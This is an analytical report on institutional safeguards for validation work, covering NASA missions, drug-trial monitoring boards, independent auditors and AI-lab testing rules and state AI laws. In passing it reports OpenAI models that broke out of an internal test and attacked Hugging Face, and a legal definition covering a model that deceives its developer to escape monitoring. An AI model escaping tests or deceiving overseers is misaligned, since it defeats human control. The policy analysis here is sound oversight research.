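Young's panel explained the failures this way. The positions of the planets fix a Mars mission's launch date, and missing it means waiting 26 months. The rocket fixes the spacecraft's weight. If managers also fix the science and the cost, only the margins and the risk can vary.

Deep Space 1, a successful mission from the same laboratory, supports this. Launched in 1998 to test new technology, it also had thin margins and an inexperienced manager. But it did not depend on a planetary launch window, so managers delayed it by several months and dropped some requirements, and senior JPL staff stepped in to help. Pathfinder could not move its date, but Spear, who managed it, writes in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* that headquarters let the team adjust the mission's goals to fit the budget. He thought that NASA then made the cost caps too tight for some of the next missions,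 and that taking shortcuts around important tests was never part of "faster, better, cheaper." The vaccine program compromised on the number of doses.

The programs also differed in who could block them. The vaccine companies had to satisfy the FDA and independent monitoring boards. Mars Polar Lander's own flight system manager chaired the design reviews of every subsystem, and JPL usually accepted Lockheed Martin's word that it had resolved a reviewer's concern. NASA created a separate line of engineering authority only after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

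Hurried teams also did better when they drew on existing methods and expertise. The vaccine companies had years of experience with their platforms, and Pathfinder's team borrowed specialists from across NASA and from Sandia National Laboratories. Mars '98 made little use of JPL's experts, largely because it could not afford them. The historian Howard McCurdy, whom Ward quotes, found that the low-cost approach went wrong when leaders "reduced cost and schedule faster than they lessened complexity".

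Ward, then an Air Force officer who worked on procurement, defends the program as a whole. Its 16 missions together cost less than Cassini, NASA's large mission to Saturn, and ten of them succeeded. He argues that successes per dollar matter more than successes per attempt. This is a good argument for robotic spacecraft, and Young's panel also wanted NASA to keep the approach. The argument doesn't apply to drugs or aircraft, because money saved on a failed product does not compensate the people it injured.

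Ward also says that if the method were flawed, the failures would have been spread evenly instead of clustering in 1999. The clustering is unlikely to be luck. If ten successes and six failures fell in random order, there would be less than a 1% chance of at least nine successes in the first ten missions, though this slightly overstates the evidence because the cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. But the method could also produce this pattern if people applied it more aggressively after each success, and Spear's account suggests that they did.

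A second report by the orbiter's accident board, published later (NASA, 2000), advised that a project without enough money should get more or consider cancellation before going ahead. Young's panel advised against launching a mission that wasn't ready.

### Without an emergency

One vaccine program with $13 billion and the whole government's attention is a weak basis for advice to a university spin-off. The program also had luck that money could not buy. Researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which protein to target. The pandemic made the trials quick, because a vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease. If infections had come at a quarter of the rate, Pfizer would have needed about four times as long to collect its 170 cases, or a much larger trial. A company testing a drug for a slow disease can't speed up its trials this way.

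Money did not guarantee speed, even within the program. Of the six vaccines with government support, only Pfizer's and Moderna's were authorized by the end of 2020. Judging the method by those two alone would overstate how reliably it speeds up development.

The NASA missions are the better answer to the objection, because they had ordinary budgets and no emergency. Pathfinder succeeded, and it had far less to deliver than Mars '98 for nearly the same cost. This suggests that success depends on the budget relative to the task, which a small institute can control by attempting less. Intel's later processors are further evidence, since the company tested them more heavily without taking longer. But these are only a handful of cases, and the investigators knew which missions had failed when they looked for weaknesses. They would probably have found some in Pathfinder if it had crashed. The cost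 figures are less open to this bias, since they don't depend on the investigators' judgment.

Some of the vaccine program's methods would be cheap to copy. A regulator can read data as it arrives, and a company can plan its phase 3 trial while phase 2 is running, if both have staff free to do it. The FDA is trying something similar for ordinary drugs with its priority vouchers. But an institute with a modest product has a small V in the inequality above and cannot afford to lose K, so it will not manufacture before the results are in unless someone else covers the loss. If its funder demands the faster schedule without covering that loss, the institute has to save the time elsewhere, and validation is a likely place because it is usually the last large item on the plan.

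## Which institutional designs protect safety work?

An institute can make validation harder to cut by changing who pays for it, who can stop a project and who sees the results. Some designs are internal, such as a validation budget that managers cannot spend on anything else, and others depend on outsiders, such as auditors or regulators. The evidence ranges from a field experiment to reasoning from a few failures, and the best of it often comes from factories, submarines or drug trials. The table lists the designs with the strongest evidence first.

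| Design | What it guards against | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Audits by people the institute does not choose or pay | Favorable reports from auditors who want repeat business | A field experiment, on factory pollution |
| Published test results | Selective reporting | A statistical comparison of drugs |
| Independent data monitoring boards | Reluctance to stop a trial | Trials that boards stopped |
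| Technical authority outside the project | Managers who set their own margins | US submarine losses before and after |
| Independent testers with their own funding | Lenient tests by a product's owners | Faults found in particular weapons |
| Deadlines that can move | Validation squeezed at the end of a schedule | Indirect, from drug reviews and spacecraft |
| Stage gates and stopping rules | Projects that continue on momentum | Cases that point both ways |
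| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Bad news that stays inside | Mostly cases where reporting failed |
| A reserved validation budget | Money drifting toward the launch | Plausible only |
| Minimum test periods | Races to release | Plausible only |
| Steady public funding | Fear of losing the next contract | Plausible only |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Financial stakes in good results | Plausible only |

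### Boards, gates and stopping rules

In most large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, so they cannot see whether more people are dying on it. An independent data monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians examines the results for each group at times set in advance and advises the company whether to continue. The first judgment about stopping therefore comes from people whose jobs and shares do not depend on the drug.

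In December 2006 the board monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer's new cholesterol drug, reported that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. The trial had about 15,000 patients, so the excess was roughly four deaths per 1,000 people on the drug, too few for any one doctor to notice. Pfizer had spent around $800 million on torcetrapib and abandoned it within days.

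Boards also have to guard against false alarms. If a drug has no effect and a board tests the data five times at the usual 5% level, there is about a 14% chance that at least one test will look significant. Boards therefore set a stricter level for each test, about 1.6% in one common scheme. As a result, the evidence of a real harm has to be stronger before a board can stop a trial on statistical grounds alone.

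A clinical trial's safety monitoring board can only advise, and the company usually appoints and pays its members. The board also sees only the harms that doctors report. Before Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, researchers in the field had promptly reported 6% of deaths and illnesses, so a board relying on those reports would have missed most of the warning signs. Small early trials often have no board.

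A stage gate applies the same idea to a whole project. Before work begins, the institute writes down what the project must show to get money for the next stage. A stopping rule specifies in advance what harm will halt the work, such as one severe side effect in a trial. If each volunteer has a chance p of such a reaction, the rule halts a trial of n people with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore protects better against common harms than rare ones. With 18 volunteers, the rule has an 85% chance of halting the trial if the reaction affects 10% of people, but only a 17% chance if it affects 1%.

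A gate also protects nobody if the people running the trial can set it aside, as the FDA alleged had happened at Penn. Outsiders seem to make gates firmer. The one-drug cancer companies that Guedj and Scharfstein studied went ahead most readily when they had enough cash to proceed without outside approval. But when an outsider pays only for good results, managers postpone the hardest tests, as GAO found in weapons programs. They have less reason to avoid a hard test if the gate requires the team to run it, with the chance to fix a fault and try again, than if the gate requires a pass the first time.

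### Publishing the results

Mandatory publication has better statistical evidence behind it than most of these designs. Hsu, Lee, Moon and Oh found that it led to safer but fewer drugs. A company gains less from a flattering trial if it expects doctors and rivals to read its disappointing results, and other companies can avoid repeating its failures.

Publication does not protect safety work when companies choose what to publish. They can change a trial's objectives after seeing the data, or report only the tests they finished. Requiring them to publish the original test plan with the results would expose both practices. It would also let outsiders see how much of the planned testing was never done, which they cannot tell from the results alone. The public can also lose access to published reports, as it did when the Pentagon's testing office took down the links to its old ones.

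### An engineering authority outside the project

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had come to tolerate these strikes without enough engineering justification. The program's safety staff had been silent about them, and the Board wrote that this silence "undermined oversight", because safety staff who do not speak up cannot act as a check.

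The board's recommendations, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, called for moving certain decisions from the shuttle program to an independent technical authority. Only this authority could grant waivers of technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, own the records of hazards and failures, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's cost or schedule.

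Each power addresses part of the problem Diane Vaughan found after Challenger. In her account, the engineers who worked on the booster seals gradually redefined damage as normal. Under the board's plan, a group with no launch date to meet would decide what counted as normal. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

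The design had precedents, including the US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, which the board compared with NASA. Under SUBSAFE, project managers cannot waive a technical requirement on their own authority. The Navy started the program after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. It had lost 16 submarines outside combat in the previous half century, and it has lost none certified under the program since. Few safety designs have such a long record, though SUBSAFE does not account for all of the improvement, because submarines, crews and rescue methods also got better over those decades.

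NASA's own record is less informative. The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011 and never lost another crew. But it had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 safe flights.

The 2006 launch of Discovery shows how the design works in practice. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching that summer because foam might still come off the shuttle's fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, approved the launch anyway, reasoning that the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well. Engineers' objections to launching Challenger in 1986 had never reached NASA's top managers, but in 2006 the objections were on record and Griffin had to explain why he overruled them. Still, neither objector could stop the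 launch, because the final decision belonged to Griffin, who was responsible for both safety and schedule.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that these changes would be "internally resisted" and asked NASA to send Congress annual reports on its progress. A later NASA review extended the finding about weak and dependent safety organizations from the shuttle to the whole agency. The design would be expensive for an ordinary institute because it needs a second group of engineers good enough to challenge the first. A university center with 20 staff would probably have to share such a group with others or hire it from outside.

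### Independent testers and movable deadlines

Testers who belong to another organization can look for faults without worrying about harm to the project. The Pentagon's testing office exposed serious weaknesses in the Army's weapons, and in 2025 a single memo removed most of the office's authorized civilian positions. An independent tester therefore needs protected funding as well as a separate chain of command. A multi-year budget set by law would be harder to cut than one that depends on the department whose products are being tested.

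Testers also need access early enough to matter. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that AI labs had often given outsiders only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, which is too late to catch trouble during internal use. Many risks also depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine if they have access only to the model. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, would gain work if labs admitted embedded evaluators as it recommends. But its point is sound, because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so from an internal test. Embedded evaluators may still come to depend on the lab's goodwill, because a lab that admits them voluntarily can ask them to leave.

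Movable deadlines help keep late building from using up the time for validation. Managers of Deep Space 1 delayed its launch by months and the mission succeeded, while NASA's Mars '98 missions had fixed launch dates that left no room for delay. In studies of drug approvals, decisions that officials rush to finish before a deadline also seem to be somewhat worse.

The rules for extending a deadline matter as much as whether it can be extended. The FDA may extend a review by three months when a company submits major new data. This helps a reviewer who is waiting for evidence from the company, but not one who has all the data and needs more time to assess it. A useful extension would let reviewers ask for a few more weeks to work on a drug's label without the request counting against the agency's target. Without some check, officials may use these extensions to delay easy decisions, so the agency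 would have to record the reason for each one.

### Who holds a stake in the result

The US Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, requires the institutions it funds to deal with researchers' financial interests. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Objectivity in Research* set out the first rules in July 1995, four years before Gelsinger joined the Penn trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research* explains that the rules cover every institution that receives research money from the service. Researchers tell their institution about "significant" financial interests, and the institution decides whether an interest could bias the research and what to do about it.

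The government tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in 2011. According to Policy & Medicine's *National Institutes of Health Final Rule on Conflict of Interest Summary* (2011), the disclosure threshold generally fell from $10,000 to $5,000, and researchers had to disclose every significant interest related to their work for the institution. Institutions also had to make more information public and train their researchers. The Department of Health and Human Services (2011) gave them until August 24, 2012, to comply fully.

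A lower disclosure threshold would have made no difference at Penn, which had known about James Wilson's multimillion-dollar stake for years. The weakness was in what the rules require after disclosure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), managing a conflict "can include reducing or eliminating" it, so an institution may choose a milder measure, as Penn did when it let Wilson keep his shares. The rules cover investigators' stakes but not an institution's own, such as Penn's. They also exempt Phase I SBIR projects, so the small firms with the least internal oversight also get the least federal oversight.

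A cap on shareholdings goes further than disclosure because it removes the financial incentive. But Jensen and Thursby found that royalties or shares give inventors a reason to stay with a project that needs their help, and some useful inventions would go undeveloped without them. A better compromise may be to let inventors keep their shares but bar them from choosing patients, judging side effects or deciding whether to continue. That would not address prestige, which seems to have mattered more than money at the Karolinska Institute.

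### Money that does not depend on the launch

The simplest design is a validation budget that managers may not spend on anything else. In the 12-month lab described earlier, a licensing target that tripled the reward for demonstrations cut validation from six months to three. A floor of five months would have limited the cut to one month, whatever the rewards. Both James Wilson's account of the Penn trial and the inquiry into NASA's lost Mars missions describe projects that never had enough money or staff to check their work. That is a good reason to think a reserved budget would help, though it is not evidence that one has helped in practice.

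A reserved test budget protects money but not time. Suppose building overruns by three months, leaving one month for testing before a fixed launch date. With its full budget, the team can hire more testers to run some tests in parallel, but it can't shorten a test that needs patients to take a drug for a year. The reserve therefore has to cover time too, so that each week of delay in building moves the launch by a week. Managers can also get around the rule by relabeling other work. They can easily record a customer demonstration as "user testing" in the accounts, so the rule needs a clear definition of what counts as testing.

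Steady public funding would reduce the pressure on the institute as a whole. Germany's Fraunhofer institutes get around 70% of their contract research revenue from industry contracts and publicly financed projects. The federal and state governments provide the other 30% as base funding. Fraunhofer uses this base funding for "pre-competitive research", done before companies compete over products, to develop solutions that should become useful within five to ten years.

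An institute that gets 30% of its revenue from base funding and 70% from contracts and projects loses less when a customer leaves over a failed test. If the customer provided a tenth of its contract and project income, the institute loses 7% of its revenue, compared with 10% if it had no base funding. The difference is small, and 70% of the income still depends on satisfying the people who order the work. A much larger share of base funding would protect the institute better, but it would also weaken its incentive to do research that anybody wants.

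Institutes do not have to spend base funding on validation, and it has not removed the pressure to transfer technology. Science Business' *Fraunhofer* reports that the organization's president, Holger Hanselka, was pleased with record revenue from industry in 2025 and wanted German innovators to be "better, faster and more innovative" than their competitors. If a government tied the grant to contract income, base funding would reinforce the pressure it was supposed to relieve. To judge whether base funding protects safety work, an investigator could compare the test plans of institutes that do similar work but have high and low shares of it.

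### A fixed wait before use

If a minimum test period makes every company wait 20 days, none can gain a lead by testing for five. Hill and Stein's findings support this reasoning, since scientists who feared a rival shortened their projects even when no rival existed.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days for testing as appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. The longest documented access for outside testers of a recent model seems to have been METR's access to GPT-5, which began on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release. METR spent about three of those four weeks on active tests.

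Waiting periods usually end when a model is released to the public, which may be the wrong event to tie them to. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company's own staff could misuse an unreleased model and that thieves could steal it from storage. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from AI Futures Notes, similarly objects that a company that delays only the public release can keep developing its models and using them internally.

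In November 2026 a LessWrong user proposed a rule that begins earlier. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a lab should file a hash of each new model version with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the model's weights, and in practice any change to the weights produces a different one. The auditor can therefore confirm later that the model in use is the one on file, without ever holding the model. The procedure has these steps:

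1. The lab saves a version of the model during training and files its hash.
2. The lab tests that version for a fixed number of calendar days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to appear.
3. Until the wait is over, nobody may use the version for anything except safety testing, though the lab may go on training it.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage. A standards body or legislature then confirms or revokes the exception.

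The rule would cover a family of models once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. A lab that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty. The proposal deliberately lets training continue during the wait. If training had to stop too, labs would save fewer versions for testing and could accumulate ideas and computing power for a sudden jump when the wait ended.

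The hash proves that time has passed, but it doesn't prove that anyone tested the model. A lab could comply by filing the hash and doing nothing for ten days. The wait could also stretch testing staff. If a lab filed a new version every week under a 90-day rule, the same staff would have to cover about 13 waiting versions at any time. The starting period of 10 days is also only about a third as long as 20 business days, which take 28 calendar days. The best argument for the rule is that a lab that has to wait anyway loses no time by testing.

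In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for research, and it is too soon to tell whether testing improves as a result. The available estimates measure how much such waits would delay AI development, not whether they improve safety. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait after each frontier model would postpone superintelligence by about 126 days, because research would continue on the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge that limiting the computing power labs use for research would slow AI development about as well as such waits, or slightly better. However, such a limit would not guarantee testing time for any model.

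### What three states require of AI labs

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but no state has set a minimum test period. The laws apply most strictly to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as following the same template. New York's figures in the table come from The Paypers' article *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

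| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |

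The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to describe how it tests for catastrophic risks and how it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and then to follow that description. By the time it releases each new model, the developer must also report a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went without a model card for about three weeks in 2025, and a large developer could now be fined for that if its model were covered. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

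The developer's report need not say how many days or staff the tests took, or which planned tests the company dropped. The developer also writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose framework promised two days of testing would comply by testing for two days. This flexibility is partly intentional. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving the government the means to check their claims. It says California still needs better evaluation and more complete information about serious incidents.

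The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, nobody was reported hurt. Whether the law would require a report of such an attack depends on whether the models' conduct counts as that kind of deception, and the company would judge that first. A duty to report near misses would catch more incidents but would also produce many reports about trivial events.

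Employees can fill some of the gap if the law protects them. California bars a developer from punishing staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a worker shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to directors every quarter.

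These protections cover only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports to listed recipients, who do not include outside evaluators or journalists. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. Telling METR about a problem would not by itself be protected under the new law, though older whistleblower laws still apply. The new law also would not have covered staff who told reporters about OpenAI's shortened tests.

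### Audits, and who chooses the auditor

Illinois went further than the other two states by becoming the first state to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, which gave the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not require them.

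The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the text one chamber sends to the other, forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other and forbids the developer to make payment depend on the audit's result. Auditors get access to unredacted material, though the developer may require them to read it on its premises and may limit their notes. They must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

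The developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the following year. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment with 473 of these factories, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues changed the arrangement for about half. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

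This is the strongest evidence for any design in the table, but it comes from a field where a second person can repeat a measurement with the same instrument. Auditors of AI safety often have no agreed standard to measure against. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, fears that if such auditors had to approve a company's argument that a model is safe, the result would be "safetywashing or regulatory capture", with companies continuing dangerously but with official approval. An Illinois audit checks whether the company did what it said it would do, which is easier to determine. Its findings are therefore more likely to be reliable, but it is less likely to reveal that the company promised too little.

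The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, may have auditors sooner. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Stan describes these pledges as voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

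Fines alone would do little to enforce these requirements. A developer at the $500 million threshold takes in almost $10 million a week, so the profit from launching a few weeks early could easily exceed the $1 million maximum for a first violation. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. Publicity will probably matter more than the penalties, so it is important that the published reports are specific.

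### What delay costs

Every design here takes time or money, and delay harms the people who would have benefited from the product. Suppose that a drug would save L lives a month, and that m more months of testing have a chance q of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill H people. The extra testing saves lives on balance if

q · H > m · L

If a drug would save 50 lives a month, delaying it for three more months of testing would lose 150 lives. If the chance of finding a fault is 10%, the fault would have to kill more than 1,500 people to justify the delay. When a product replaces an adequate one, delay loses almost no lives, so even a small chance of finding a serious fault justifies months of testing. Delaying the Operation Warp Speed vaccines would have lost far more lives, because thousands of people were dying every day.

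The designs differ in how much delay they cause. A data monitoring board adds almost none, and it can shorten a trial that is clearly succeeding. Publishing a test plan takes a few days. A second engineering authority requires extra salaries, but it slows a project mainly when it finds a problem. A fixed waiting period delays every product, including safe ones, so it makes most sense where faults are hard to undo after release. Exceptions can reduce the delay, but each one gives companies in a hurry a chance to argue that they qualify.

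Longer tests can also change which products companies develop. Budish and colleagues found fewer trials of drugs that need many years of testing, partly because the patent term runs during the trials. A regulator that required longer tests might therefore get safer drugs for fast-progressing diseases but fewer drugs for slow-progressing ones. Extending the patent by the added testing time would remove much of that effect, but patients or their insurers would pay higher prices for longer.

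A careful AI lab that holds back a model also loses sales to a rival that doesn't, and the public may gain little if the rival's model is just as dangerous. A rule that binds every competitor reduces this problem, and the three state laws apply to any large developer that does business in the state. They leave out smaller developers, which spares start-ups the expense of an audit. But a company with $400 million in revenue could then face far fewer duties than its rivals, even if its model is as powerful as theirs.
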